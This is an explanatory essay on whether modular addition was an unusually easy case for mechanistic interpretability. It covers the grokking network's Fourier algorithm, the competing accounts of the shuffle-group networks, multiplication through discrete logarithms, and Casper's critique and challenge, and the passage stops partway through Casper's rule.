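# Was modular addition an unrepresentatively easy target for mechanistic interpretability?

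## The network that was reverse-engineered, and the dispute about it

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computation that its weights and activations carry out. The weights are numbers that are adjusted during training and then stay fixed, while the activations are computed anew for each input. The most ambitious form of this work is reverse-engineering, which means recovering the algorithm that a trained network runs and then showing, by intervening on the network, that it does run that algorithm.

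One of the best-known reverse-engineering results in mechanistic interpretability concerns a very small network that adds two whole numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reported that they had worked out its algorithm completely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still treats networks of this type as the controlled setting where researchers have most completely followed a mechanism as it forms during training. Some researchers take the result as a sign that people can understand neural networks in general, while others reply that this network was about as easy a target as anyone could have picked.

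### The task and the network

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock because the count starts over after twelve. Any positive whole number p, called the modulus, can take the place of twelve, and (a + b) mod p is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 7, for example, 5 + 4 gives 2. Nanda and colleagues chose p = 113, so a and b each run from 0 to 112, and the whole task fits in a table of 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs with one correct answer each.

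They trained a one-layer transformer on this table. Transformers are the networks behind today's language models, and this one is a small version with the same kinds of parts. It reads three symbols, or tokens: a, b and an equals sign. Each of the 113 numbers is a separate symbol, and nothing in the input indicates that 5 lies between 4 and 6.

The first part of the network, the embedding, is a lookup table that gives each token a list of 128 adjustable numbers. The attention layer then moves information between the three positions. Each of its four heads divides its attention among the tokens in shares that add up to one, and copies a mixture of their contents, in those proportions, to the position of the equals sign. The equals sign gets only 0.1% to 0.4% of the attention on average, so in practice each head splits its attention between a and b. Next is the multilayer perceptron (MLP),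 a block of 512 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it, and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU. Last, the output matrices turn the neurons' activations into 113 scores, or logits, one for each candidate answer c. The candidate with the highest score is the network's answer.

Nanda and colleagues left out layer normalisation (LayerNorm), a rescaling step common in larger transformers, which would have added another nonlinear operation to untangle. The network has roughly 227,000 adjustable parameters, while language models have billions.

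They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 pairs and kept the rest for testing. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, or passes through all the training pairs. They also applied strong weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps helping to reduce the error.

### Grokking

The network had 227,000 adjustable numbers and fewer than 4,000 training examples, so it could store the examples one by one, and at first it did. Its accuracy on the training pairs quickly reached 100%, while its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. After around 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

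Researchers call this late jump grokking. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first described it in *Grokking*, where networks trained on small tables of this sort went from chance level to perfect generalisation well after they had overfitted, meaning that they matched their training examples without a rule that extends to new ones. In 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a public replication with the same modulus, the network passed 99% accuracy on its 3,830 training pairs at epoch 136, then stayed near chance on the other pairs for thousands of epochs.

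Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered the network to study grokking. They wanted a quantity that changes smoothly during the long flat stretch and so reveals what is happening before the jump. They reasoned that knowing the final algorithm would give them one, because they could then measure how much of it was already present in earlier snapshots of the network. They divided training into three phases. Up to about epoch 1,400, the network memorised its training pairs. From then until about epoch 9,400, the general algorithm formed, although accuracy on unseen pairs hardly moved. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only in this last phase, which on their account was after the network had learned the algorithm.

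"Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability" explains the switch from memorising to generalising by how much weight each requires. Memorising takes more weight as the number of examples grows, while a general rule takes the same amount however many cases it covers, so with enough data weight decay favours the rule. Several side experiments fit this explanation. The network did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation, and it generalised straight away when trained on 60% or more of the pairs. The paper still labels its fuller account of why the change is so abrupt as speculation.

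Grokking therefore depends on the settings and is not unique to arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. They attributed its dramatic form on algorithmic data to the way the network learns to represent its inputs, and this particular network is famous for its representation.

### The algorithm

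The network turns addition into rotation. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, adds the two angles, and compares the total with the angle of every candidate answer. For example, take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. If each number n sits n/7 of the way around the circle, the two angles add up to 9/7 of a full turn, which is the same position as 2/7, so the answer is 2.

Seven numbers spread evenly round a circle lie w = 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees apart, so the number 5 sits at 5w ≈ 257.1 degrees and the number 4 at 4w ≈ 205.7 degrees. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4. Internal quantities like these, which rise and fall as a wave when the input number increases, are called Fourier features. The network doesn't need to calculate these values, because the embedding is a lookup table that can hold any value for any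 symbol.

To add the angles, the network uses two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

With the numbers above, these come to −0.22 and 0.97, which are the cosine and sine of about 102.9 degrees, the angle of the number 2. The true total was 462.9 degrees, but cosines and sines repeat after every full turn, so the extra turn makes no difference and the network does not need to divide to get the remainder.

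Multiplication is the hard part of this step. Networks add and rescale easily, but the identities require multiplying a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, and only the nonlinear parts of the network can do that. Attention supplies some of these products. The share of attention that a head gives to a also depends on b, and the head multiplies that share by the content it copies from a, so its output contains terms such as cos(wa) cos(wb). Nanda and colleagues found that two of the four heads do this, while the other two mainly amplify the embedding. The neurons supply the remaining products. A neuron that squared its input would turn x + y into an expression containing 2xy, and the bend in ReLU has a similar enough effect. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, an introduction to the subject, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues at Google (2023) prove that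 a small network built on this plan is exactly correct when its neurons square their inputs, and note that the ReLU version is only approximately correct.

Finally, the network scores each candidate c by cos(w(a + b − c)). This expands into

cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

and since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for any given c, the output matrices can store them, and the score is a plain weighted sum of two values that the network already has. For 5 + 4 modulo 7 the scores are:

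| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The cosine reaches 1 only when a + b − c is a multiple of 7, so c = 2 gets the highest score. The other scores decrease in equal pairs on either side of it.

With p = 113 the same method still picks the right answer, but by a small margin. Neighbouring numbers are only about 3.2 degrees apart, and the cosine of 3.2 degrees is about 0.9985, so the right answer scores only about 0.0015 higher than its closest competitors. Changing the step size does not widen this margin. The step can be any multiple of 360/113 degrees, or w = 2πk/113 in radians, where the whole number k is the frequency, the number of times the wave repeats as the input runs through its range. Because 113 is prime, changing the frequency only assigns the same 113 scores to the candidates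 in a different order.

Adding several frequencies together does help. With k = 14, the highest-scoring wrong answers are those that miss by 8, which score 0.998, and those that miss by 16, which score 0.994. With k = 35, a miss by 8 scores −0.990, so adding the two waves brings its total close to zero. A miss by 16 still scores 0.961 with k = 35, but well below zero with k = 52. The trained network uses five key frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the five waves count equally (a simplification), the correct answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

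The network could also have magnified a single wave. But to win by ten points, that wave would have to be about 6,500 units high, compared with about four units for each of five waves, and weight decay penalizes large weights. Pearce and colleagues say this is why their own network, trained on addition modulo 67, uses several frequencies. That network has 24 neurons and no attention layer, and it learned a closely related solution. The algorithm itself is tiny, since five neurons were enough for perfect accuracy when they gave a network the circle ready-made.

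### What the authors claimed

Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm. They based this on wave patterns in the network's weights and activations, and on ablations, in which they removed or replaced parts of the network's activity and checked its output. Removing the five key frequencies from the output scores made the network perform worse than chance, while removing all the other frequencies slightly improved its performance.

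They also trained four more networks with the same design and different random starting weights. All four ran the same algorithm with three or four key frequencies each, though the frequencies differed from run to run. Networks with two layers, with other training fractions, or with the moduli 53 and 109 ran it too. Every network they trained with weight decay that generalised correctly used some version of the method. This is good evidence that the finding was not an accident of a single training run, but it tells us little about networks that learn other things, because all of these networks were learning modular addition.

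The researchers described their work as a proof of concept. They noted that it had taken extensive manual effort on a simple task with a single circuit (a part of a network that carries out one identifiable computation). They wrote that nobody yet knew whether the approach would scale to large models, or whether everything such models do has an explanation that humans can understand.

Neel Nanda, who led the project as an independent researcher, was blunter in a later review of his own work. He was proud of it and thought its main contribution was to prove that mechanistic interpretability is possible, by recovering a nontrivial and unexpected algorithm from a trained network. But he thought people often overrate it. He wrote that he had, half by accident, picked a problem that people already cared about for other reasons and on which interpretability was "unusually easy", since the model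 was small and the task clean. He added that real models are far more complicated, and that he and his co-authors had not fully understood some details of even this one.

The embedding contains six frequencies of noticeable size, but only five play a significant part later on, and Nanda did not know why. He also found neurons that belong to no particular frequency and fire on every input, and was unsure what use they were to the network. Measured by loss and accuracy, neither gap undermines the main account, because waves at those five frequencies alone reproduce the network's answers. But the gaps do mean that "fully" applies to the algorithm and not to every component.

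### The objection, and three claims it might touch

Critics think the concession has wider implications than Nanda draws from it. They argue that success on modular addition is weak evidence that people can reverse-engineer neural networks, because the task has perfectly regular structure and textbook mathematics, the network does nothing else, and a computer can check every possible input in moments. The success may reflect the choice of target more than the strength of the method. Stephen Casper, an AI researcher who set a rival puzzle on the same grid of number pairs, has made a version of this argument. Critics can accept every measurement in the analysis and still doubt that it bears on the networks people worry about.

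People have used the network as evidence for at least three different claims, and whether the objection succeeds depends on which claim is at issue.

In his review, Nanda defends the existence claim, which is that at least one trained network contains an algorithm that people can recover. One good example, even an easy one, establishes this claim, so only a flaw in the analysis would undermine it.

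The typicality claim is that networks in general contain such algorithms and that people can understand them as fully. The objection is strongest against this claim, because the modular addition network is a single case and, by Nanda's own account, an unusually easy one. It would be weak evidence about networks in general even if every detail of the analysis were beyond dispute. The 2023 paper does not make the typicality claim, and its remarks about scaling come close to rejecting it.

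The transfer claim is that methods or findings from this network help explain larger ones, which could be true even if the network is unrepresentative. Pearce and colleagues compare small modular addition networks to fruit flies, which are simple enough for neuroscientists to map synapse by synapse and still teach them about nervous systems more broadly. Nanda and colleagues considered it relatively plausible that researchers would recover only fragments of large models and make sense of them by analogy with smaller ones. The fruit fly comparison doesn't settle whether this happens, so researchers have to look inside larger networks to see whether the same features appear and the same methods work there.

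### Four possible sources of ease

"Easy" covers several things that need not go together, and a network can have one of them without the others.

Modular addition is highly symmetric. Adding 1 to a and subtracting 1 from b leaves the answer unchanged, and adding 1 to a alone always moves the answer one place round the circle. The same rule therefore covers the whole addition table, so an analyst who finds the pattern in one corner can expect it everywhere else.

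The mathematics was also known in advance. Fourier analysis, which splits a pattern into waves, long predates neural networks, and the identities for adding angles are in school textbooks. This prior knowledge is separate from the task's symmetry, since a task could have a great deal of structure that no mathematician has yet described. Knowing the mathematics did not make the answer obvious beforehand, since Nanda considered the algorithm unexpected.

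The network also has only 12,769 possible inputs, so the researchers could run it on every one and plot any neuron's activation across all of them. Ordinary addition of two five-digit numbers, which they tried as a side experiment, has about 10 billion possible pairs, although its mathematics is just as familiar.

Finally, the network's only task was to add numbers modulo 113, so everything that remained in it after training served that task. Weight decay had removed most of what the network had stored earlier in training. In a language model, the same neurons can take part in many unrelated tasks, so an analyst has to find the part responsible for a behaviour before explaining it.

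## How the task's symmetry and known mathematics revealed the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues benefited from both the task's symmetry and the mathematics already known about it, so it is hard to separate the two effects in their results. Other small networks help to separate them, because some learned tasks with plenty of symmetry and textbook mathematics, yet researchers still disagreed about the algorithm or missed it.

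### Why sines and cosines are the natural coordinates

Raising a by 1 and lowering b by 1 leaves the answer unchanged, so the 113 pairs that give each answer lie along one diagonal of the 113 × 113 grid, which wraps around at the edges. A network that has learned the rule should treat all the pairs on a diagonal alike, and its score for a candidate c should depend only on a + b − c.

To see why this favours waves, take any list of 113 values, one for each possible a, and move every value one place round the clock. Most lists come out looking different. A wave comes out as a wave of the same frequency, because

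cos(w(a + 1)) = cos(w) cos(wa) − sin(w) sin(wa)

and cos(w) and sin(w) are two fixed numbers. The shifted cosine is a fixed mixture of the old cosine and the old sine, and so is the shifted sine. Each frequency thus forms a pair of coordinates, and moving the clock rotates each pair without mixing it with any other. No other way of dividing the list into parts this small has that property.

The Fourier transform converts a list into these coordinates by measuring how much of each wave the list contains. A list of 113 values has 56 frequencies, since k and 113 − k give the same waves apart from a sign. Each frequency has a cosine and a sine, and adding one constant brings the total to 113 numbers, so the conversion loses no information.

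For a table with two inputs, the transform uses 12,769 products of a wave in a and a wave in b. The symmetry rules out almost all of them, because a quantity that depends only on a + b can contain only products whose two waves share a frequency. That leaves four products for each of the 56 frequencies, plus the constant. A researcher who knows this can identify in advance the 225 coefficients that matter in the output scores, and can attribute the rest to noise or leftover memorisation.

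However, the symmetry is a property of the task, and the network did not have to use it. While the network was still memorising its training pairs, it did not use the frequencies it later relied on. The symmetry also does not determine how many of the 56 frequencies a network will use. The measurements were a real test of the proposed algorithm because they could have come out differently.

### What the transform showed in the addition network

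Early in the project, Tom Lieberum, one of Nanda's co-authors, noticed that the network's internal activity was periodic. Nanda and colleagues then applied the Fourier transform to each part of the network and found the same five key frequencies, out of a possible 56, throughout.

The output scores contain only 20 components of significant size. These are the four products for each of the five key frequencies, as expected from the task's symmetry.

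The map from the 512 neurons to the 113 output scores is just as compact. Its matrix could have a rank, or number of independent patterns, as high as 113, but its rank is about 10. The ten patterns are the cosine and sine of each key frequency, and an approximation built from them alone differs from the matrix by less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. In effect, the output depends on ten quantities computed from the neurons. Nanda and colleagues calculated these quantities for every input pair and found that a single wave in a + b accounted for between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variation in each.

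The researchers also approximated the network's output scores directly. The network produces about 1.44 million scores over the whole table (113 candidates for each of 12,769 pairs), and a sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), with one fitted weight per frequency, explained 95% of their variance. Replacing the real scores with this formula lowered the network's loss (a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability) on unseen pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the remaining 5% did not help the network answer correctly.

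Ablating the neurons gave the same result as ablating the output scores. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' activity raised the loss to 5.27, compared with about 4.73 for giving all 113 candidates equal probability. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss.

For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula using a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation, and replacing all 433 with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

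These results are unusually clean, and the analysts needed only a standard transform to get them. It also helped that they listed the numbers in the usual order, from 0 to 112, which happens to make the waves visible for addition.

### From clocks to shuffles

The numbers 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two members into a third and can always be undone. The set must also have a member that leaves the others unchanged when combined with them, and how a longer chain is bracketed must not affect the result. The 120 ways of shuffling five objects form another group, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order matters, since swapping the first two objects and then the second and third gives a different arrangement from doing the swaps in the reverse order.

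In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) asked whether the rotation method is a special case of a method that works for every finite group. Their proposal relies on representation theory, a branch of mathematics that assigns a square matrix to each member of a group, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined member. On a clock, the matrices are 2 × 2 rotations whose entries are cosines and sines. Representations that cannot be split into smaller ones are called irreducible. For addition modulo 113, the irreducible representations are a trivial one and one for each of the 56 frequencies.

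In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up a matrix for each of the two inputs and multiplies them. It then scores each candidate answer c by multiplying the product by the inverse of c's matrix and taking the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace is largest when the result is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. For modular addition, the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), the same score that Nanda and colleagues had found.

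In the standard four-dimensional representation of the shuffles of five objects, the trace of a shuffle is the number of objects it leaves in place, minus one. A candidate's score is therefore the number of objects that it and the correct answer send to the same place, minus one. The correct answer scores 4. A candidate that differs from it by one swap matches it on three objects and scores 2.

A second representation, the sign, is one-dimensional and records whether a shuffle takes an even or an odd number of swaps. If the network adds it with equal weight (a simplification), the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer still scores 2. The sign widens the margin in the same way that extra frequencies do on the clock.

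Chughtai and colleagues trained a network with one layer of 128 neurons to combine shuffles of five objects, and tested it much as Nanda and colleagues had tested theirs. The traces of the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores, and removing the rest did not change the loss. Seven neurons handled the sign representation, 119 handled the standard representation, and 2 never fired. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that matched the combined shuffle's matrix in the standard representation raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, well above the 4.79 of a uniform guess over 120 answers.

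They repeated the analysis on seven groups, including clock arithmetic of two sizes, the symmetries of two polygons and the shuffles of six objects, training each of two network designs from four random starts on each group. They concluded that every network used a version of the algorithm, but the representations it used varied even between networks with the same design and training data. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, a theoretical paper of 2026, examines whether networks discover irreducible representations for arbitrary finite groups. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, describes which representations a given network will learn as "still something we discover after the fact".

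In this case, the mathematical idea came before the evidence from the network. Chughtai and colleagues credit Joe Benton and Sam Marks with seeing the connection between representation theory and shuffles during a conversation at a party, and Marks with the core idea of the algorithm. Chughtai's team therefore knew what to look for, and much of what they measured was how well the network matched the proposed algorithm. This made the work much easier, but it carried a risk that a second team soon pointed out.

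### Two explanations of the same network

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) recreated the same setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. Like Chughtai and colleagues, they saw early on that activity concentrated on particular irreducible representations. But they also found that the input to an individual neuron often took only a few distinct values, each corresponding to a coset.

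A coset is a block of a group with the same size and shape as one of its subgroups (smaller groups contained within it). For example, the 24 shuffles of five objects that send the first object to the fifth place form a coset. Stander and colleagues describe a neuron that checks whether two shuffles combine into a member of one such coset, without multiplying any matrices. The first shuffle moves the object to some intermediate place, and the second moves whatever is in a particular place to the target place. The combined shuffle sends the object to the target only if those two places are the same.

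The neuron receives one number from each shuffle. In their example, each number is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on the intermediate place, and the values are chosen so that the two numbers cancel exactly when the places match. Because ReLU turns negative sums into zero, the neuron also outputs zero in some cases where the places differ, but a partner neuron with the signs reversed fires in those cases. At least one of the pair therefore fires unless the combined shuffle puts the object in the target place. With five objects and five places there are 25 such checks, which are enough to identify any of the 120 shuffles by elimination.

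To test this idea, the team used a computer to compare each neuron with every subgroup, 156 for five objects and 1,455 for six. For over 99.2% of the neurons, sorting the inputs by the cosets of some subgroup reduced the variation in what the neuron received, usually to almost nothing. Removing the neurons that did not fit left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-object networks. Flipping the sign of one shuffle's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, but flipping the signs of both left it at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which lets one neuron do what otherwise takes two, lowered the average loss from 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.69 × 10⁻¹³, a drop that Stander and colleagues say the matrix account does not predict.

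They also reinterpreted the earlier evidence. Two shuffles share one of these object-and-place cosets for each object they send to the same place, so counting shared cosets ranks the candidates in the same order as taking the trace of the standard matrix. The fit to the output scores therefore cannot distinguish between the two accounts. They reported no evidence that the embedding stored the matrices or that the neurons multiplied them, except for the sign, where the "matrix" is a single number. They added that even in this simple setting it was "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

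Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argued that both teams had described the individual neurons correctly but missed how they fit together. They trained 100 networks on the shuffles of five objects. In their account, the standard representation has five evenly spaced arrows in four-dimensional space, one for each object, and the matrix of a shuffle moves the arrows onto one another just as the shuffle moves the objects. Each neuron is assigned a pair of these arrows, and the number it receives from each shuffle measures how far one of the moved arrows points along a fixed direction shared by all the neurons in its group.

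This explains both earlier findings. A moved arrow is always one of the same five, so the neuron can receive at most five different values from each shuffle, which is the coset pattern. The values also come from the entries of the standard matrices, which is the pattern that Chughtai and colleagues had reported. If x and y are the two shuffles and z is a candidate answer, the score that one group of neurons gives to z is

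−Σ b · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′ × ReLU[a · (b − b′)]

where the sum runs over all pairs of arrows b and b′, a is the shared direction, and ρ turns a shuffle into its matrix. The inputs and the candidate appear only in the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which plays the part that a + b − c plays in addition. The networks had, at least approximately, taken on the symmetry of the task.

The account also explains why the networks trained by Chughtai and colleagues learned the standard representation far more often than another four-dimensional one, a question their paper had left open. Wu and colleagues point out that the standard representation has five arrows, so a full set of neurons for it has 5² = 25, while the other representation needs at least ten arrows and therefore at least 100 neurons.

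They then gave their explanation a stricter test than ablation. They wrote a program that builds an idealised network from the explanation, calculates the lead of its correct answer's score over the best wrong answer's, and puts an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the lead is larger than the limit, the real network must be correct. Because the idealised network is exactly symmetric, the program can find its lead on all inputs by checking just one. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running the real network on every input.

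The program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks and guaranteed nothing for roughly half. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of those networks did not fit their account. In some, the neurons that were supposed to share a direction did not all do so, and in others some pairs of arrows were missing. The researchers claim to understand only about half of the networks.

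Wu and colleagues built a similar program from the coset account, but it guaranteed nothing for any network. Many values cancel correctly, and the coset account does not specify which of them the network uses or how the output layer combines the neurons. It also leaves out a bias term (a constant added to each score) that the networks have. The matrix account does not explain how ReLU multiplies matrices. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a failed guarantee doesn't make an explanation false, since some of the worst-case assumptions in their program may have been too pessimistic. But they also repeated Stander's interventions on a network that they knew the coset account could not describe, and the results went in the same direction. That weakens the interventions, including the absolute-value test, as evidence for cosets.

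This dispute bears on how easy modular addition was, because the shuffle networks had most of the same advantages. The shuffles of five objects have a table of 14,400 entries, ample symmetry and a thoroughly studied theory, yet three teams disagreed about the mechanism. One reason is that the theory has more than one way to describe the same pattern. Addition modulo 113 avoids this problem because 113 is prime. The group's only subgroups are the whole group and the one containing just zero, which ruled out a coset explanation of the network before the analysis began.

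### Multiplication and the discrete logarithm

Modular multiplication comes closer to separating the role of symmetry from the role of known mathematics. Without zero, multiplication modulo a prime p has as much symmetry as addition, because multiplying a by any nonzero number and dividing b by the same number leaves the product unchanged. It is equivalent to addition modulo p − 1, with the numbers in a different order.

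Take p = 7 and the powers of 3. Each power is 3 times the one before, with the remainder taken after division by 7:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| A wave in the exponent | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The next power is 1 again, so the powers run through all six nonzero numbers and then repeat. A number's exponent in this table is its discrete logarithm. To multiply 5 by 4, we add their exponents, 5 + 4 = 9, and take the remainder after division by 6, which is 3. The number with exponent 3 is 6, and 5 × 4 = 20 also leaves a remainder of 6 after division by 7. Multiplication modulo 7 is therefore addition modulo 6 with the numbers relabeled, and multiplication modulo 113 is addition modulo 112.

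The last row of the table shows why the ordinary Fourier transform misses this. In order of exponent, the values form a single smooth wave. In the usual order of the numbers 1 to 6, they are 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −1, which the transform spreads over several frequencies.

In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on several operations modulo 97 and applied the ordinary Fourier transform to each. For addition, the network used a few frequencies, as in earlier work. For multiplication, it used all the frequencies about equally, with a bias towards cosines. The paper does not attempt a complete account of the multiplication algorithm.

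In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) kept the modular addition network's design and training settings but changed the task to multiplication modulo 113. After training, he analysed the embedding and neurons twice, first with the numbers in their usual order and then in order of exponent. The Gini coefficient in the comparison below measures how unevenly the embedding's strength is spread over the frequencies, from 0 for perfectly even to 1 for complete concentration.

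| Measurement | Usual order | Order of exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Key frequencies in the embedding | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The network is the same in both columns. Nguyen concluded that it multiplies by rotating angles, as in addition, except that the angles stand for exponents. The embedding can store these angles directly, as it does for addition, so the network never has to compute a discrete logarithm.

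Another 2026 paper, *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, gives partial support. It applied a spectral analysis of learning to a network that had learned multiplication modulo 97. With the numbers in their usual order, the three leading directions had weak signals scattered over frequencies 5, 19 and 38. With the numbers ordered by exponent, all three settled on frequency 29, and the signal grew by up to 5.9 times. The same relabelling reduced the signal for addition to between 0.2 and 0.3 of its former strength, so it does not simply strengthen every signal.

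Nguyen's evidence is weaker than the evidence for addition because he reports no ablations. His measurements show that the wave structure is present, but not how much the network's answers depend on it. He found the mechanism with ten primes from 59 to 113, but in only about 80% of the random starts he tried with 113. He also notes that other researchers have shown that networks of a different design can learn a different algorithm for addition.

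### If nobody had known the right coordinates

The two multiplication papers of 2024 and 2026 are a fair guide to what would have happened if the relevant mathematics had been unknown. Discrete logarithms were textbook material, and Chughtai and colleagues' 2023 paper had already stated the general principle that a network's coordinates should match the group. Furuta and colleagues still found a spectrum in which the network seemed to use every frequency. Their measurement was correct, but it described the network in coordinates that the network wasn't using. Without discrete logarithms, researchers would naturally have concluded that multiplication has a different and messier algorithm than addition.

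Some of Furuta and colleagues' results gave clues that did not depend on the choice of coordinates. They took the attention and neuron layers from a network that had learned multiplication, froze them, and trained only a new embedding and output layer for addition. The network learned addition faster than it did from scratch, and frozen layers from addition also helped with multiplication. When they froze the embedding and trained the rest, the two tasks interfered with each other. They suggested that the algorithm might transfer although the representations did not. This is what we would expect from relabelling, since the same mechanism for rotating angles can serve both tasks once each number has the right angle.

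An analyst could perhaps have worked out the right order for the numbers without number theory. Nguyen found that the multiplication network's embedding has an effective rank of about 10 out of a possible 112, and the rank can be computed without knowing how to order the numbers. If an analyst had plotted the right pair of those ten or so dimensions, the numbers should have fallen on a circle, and reading round it would have given their order. This would work for only one of the four key frequencies, 47, because the other three put several numbers at the same point. The analyst would also have had to suspect a circle, and that suspicion came from the work on addition.

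Papers disagree about how much of the solution was known in advance. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026), which studies an infinite group, describes the solutions in the earlier work on addition and finite groups as well known, so that interpretability only had to provide evidence that networks learned them. But Chughtai and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier description of their algorithm. These accounts can both be right, because the underlying mathematics was in textbooks but the algorithm built from it was not. The Coxeter paper's own group was also chosen partly because there is a known procedure for handling it.

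Researchers have also begun to study operations that do not form groups. If the modulus is not prime, some multiplications cannot be undone. Modulo 6, for instance, 1 × 2 and 4 × 2 both give 2, so the answer does not reveal which number was multiplied by 2. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) extends the representation account to such cases, provided the modulus is not divisible by any square number larger than 1. This work again relied on existing mathematics, in this case a more specialised branch of representation theory.

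Results are much less clear where no such theory is available. Furuta and colleagues also trained networks on formulas such as a² + ab + b². Networks learned (a + b)² easily and showed a few clear frequencies, but a network needed 80% of the table to generalise on a² + ab + b², and its embedding showed no sparse pattern. They call this formula non-factorizable, which is true for ordinary whole numbers, but modulo 97 it factors into (a − 35b)(a − 61b). That structure may not help the network much, because each factor mixes the two inputs, so no lookup table for single numbers can supply it. But a flat spectrum alone does not show whether the analyst has chosen the wrong coordinates or the network has no simple algorithm to find.

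## The same number grid with an arbitrary rule

The researchers who studied these addition, shuffle and multiplication networks chose the tasks themselves and knew each rule before looking inside the network. In early 2023 Stephen Casper of MIT argued that this accounted for much of the field's apparent success. To test this, he trained a similar transformer on the same grid of number pairs, using a rule he had made up, and challenged others to work out what it had learned.

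### Casper's argument

Casper's first complaint was that papers reverse-engineering small networks seldom gave a reason for their choice of task. He also thought none of the tasks was especially important for AI safety. A team that tries several tasks and writes up only the one that worked will make its methods look stronger than they are, much as a scientist can get a significant result by running many analyses and reporting one. Casper did not show that anyone had done this, but he thought it could have happened, and he asked researchers to explain their choices. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, his later review of the results, he calls such work "streetlight interpretability", after the person who looks for lost keys under the lamp because the light is better there.

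He also objected that the tasks have solutions a person can guess. Anyone who programs can write addition modulo 113 in one line, so an analyst starts with a good idea of what the network has to compute. People turn to deep learning for problems that nobody knows how to program, such as recognising a face, where the analyst has no such starting point. Casper expected the dangerous failures of advanced AI systems to be unguessable too.

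In *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, part of the same series of posts, Casper divided reverse-engineering into proposing a mechanism and testing it. He thought testing might not be very difficult, since good methods for it were appearing. Proposing a mechanism is hard because it amounts to writing a program that explains the network. Computer scientists have long tried to automate two similar jobs, writing programs from examples (program synthesis) and translating programs between languages, but the automation doesn't work well on large problems. Even translation between Python and Java depends on many hand-coded rules, and those languages, unlike a network's weights, were designed to be readable. For modular addition, a human can supply the program, so the hard step is already done. Casper concluded that reverse-engineering would become practically useful only if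 researchers automated the step of proposing mechanisms.

Some readers of the post disagreed. One argued that toy problems have often led scientists to theories that help with real ones, and that understanding small mechanisms deeply can be useful in ways that are hard to predict. Casper accepted the general point but replied that if proposing mechanisms is the bottleneck, toy problems are an easier kind of problem, not just a smaller one. He added that six years of this work had shown no clear trend towards tools that engineers would choose to use.

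He accepted the modular addition analysis, which he thought left little room for doubt about how that network works. His criticism that the mechanisms are easy to guess only partly applies to it. The researchers knew the rule, but Nanda had not expected the rotation algorithm, and the team found it after noticing waves in the network's activity. The shuffle networks are better evidence for his view of which step is hard, because three teams knew the rule and still proposed three different mechanisms.

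### The rule and the network

Casper's rule takes two numbers x and y from 0 to 112 and returns a yes or a no, written as 1 or 0. It keeps a running score that starts at zero:

1. Add 3 if x² is less than 200√y.
2. Subtract 2 if y² is less than 600√x.
3. Raise x to the power 1.5, drop the decimals, take the remainder after division by 8, and add that remainder minus 5.
4. If x + y is less than 133 and the score is now below −3, add 5.5.

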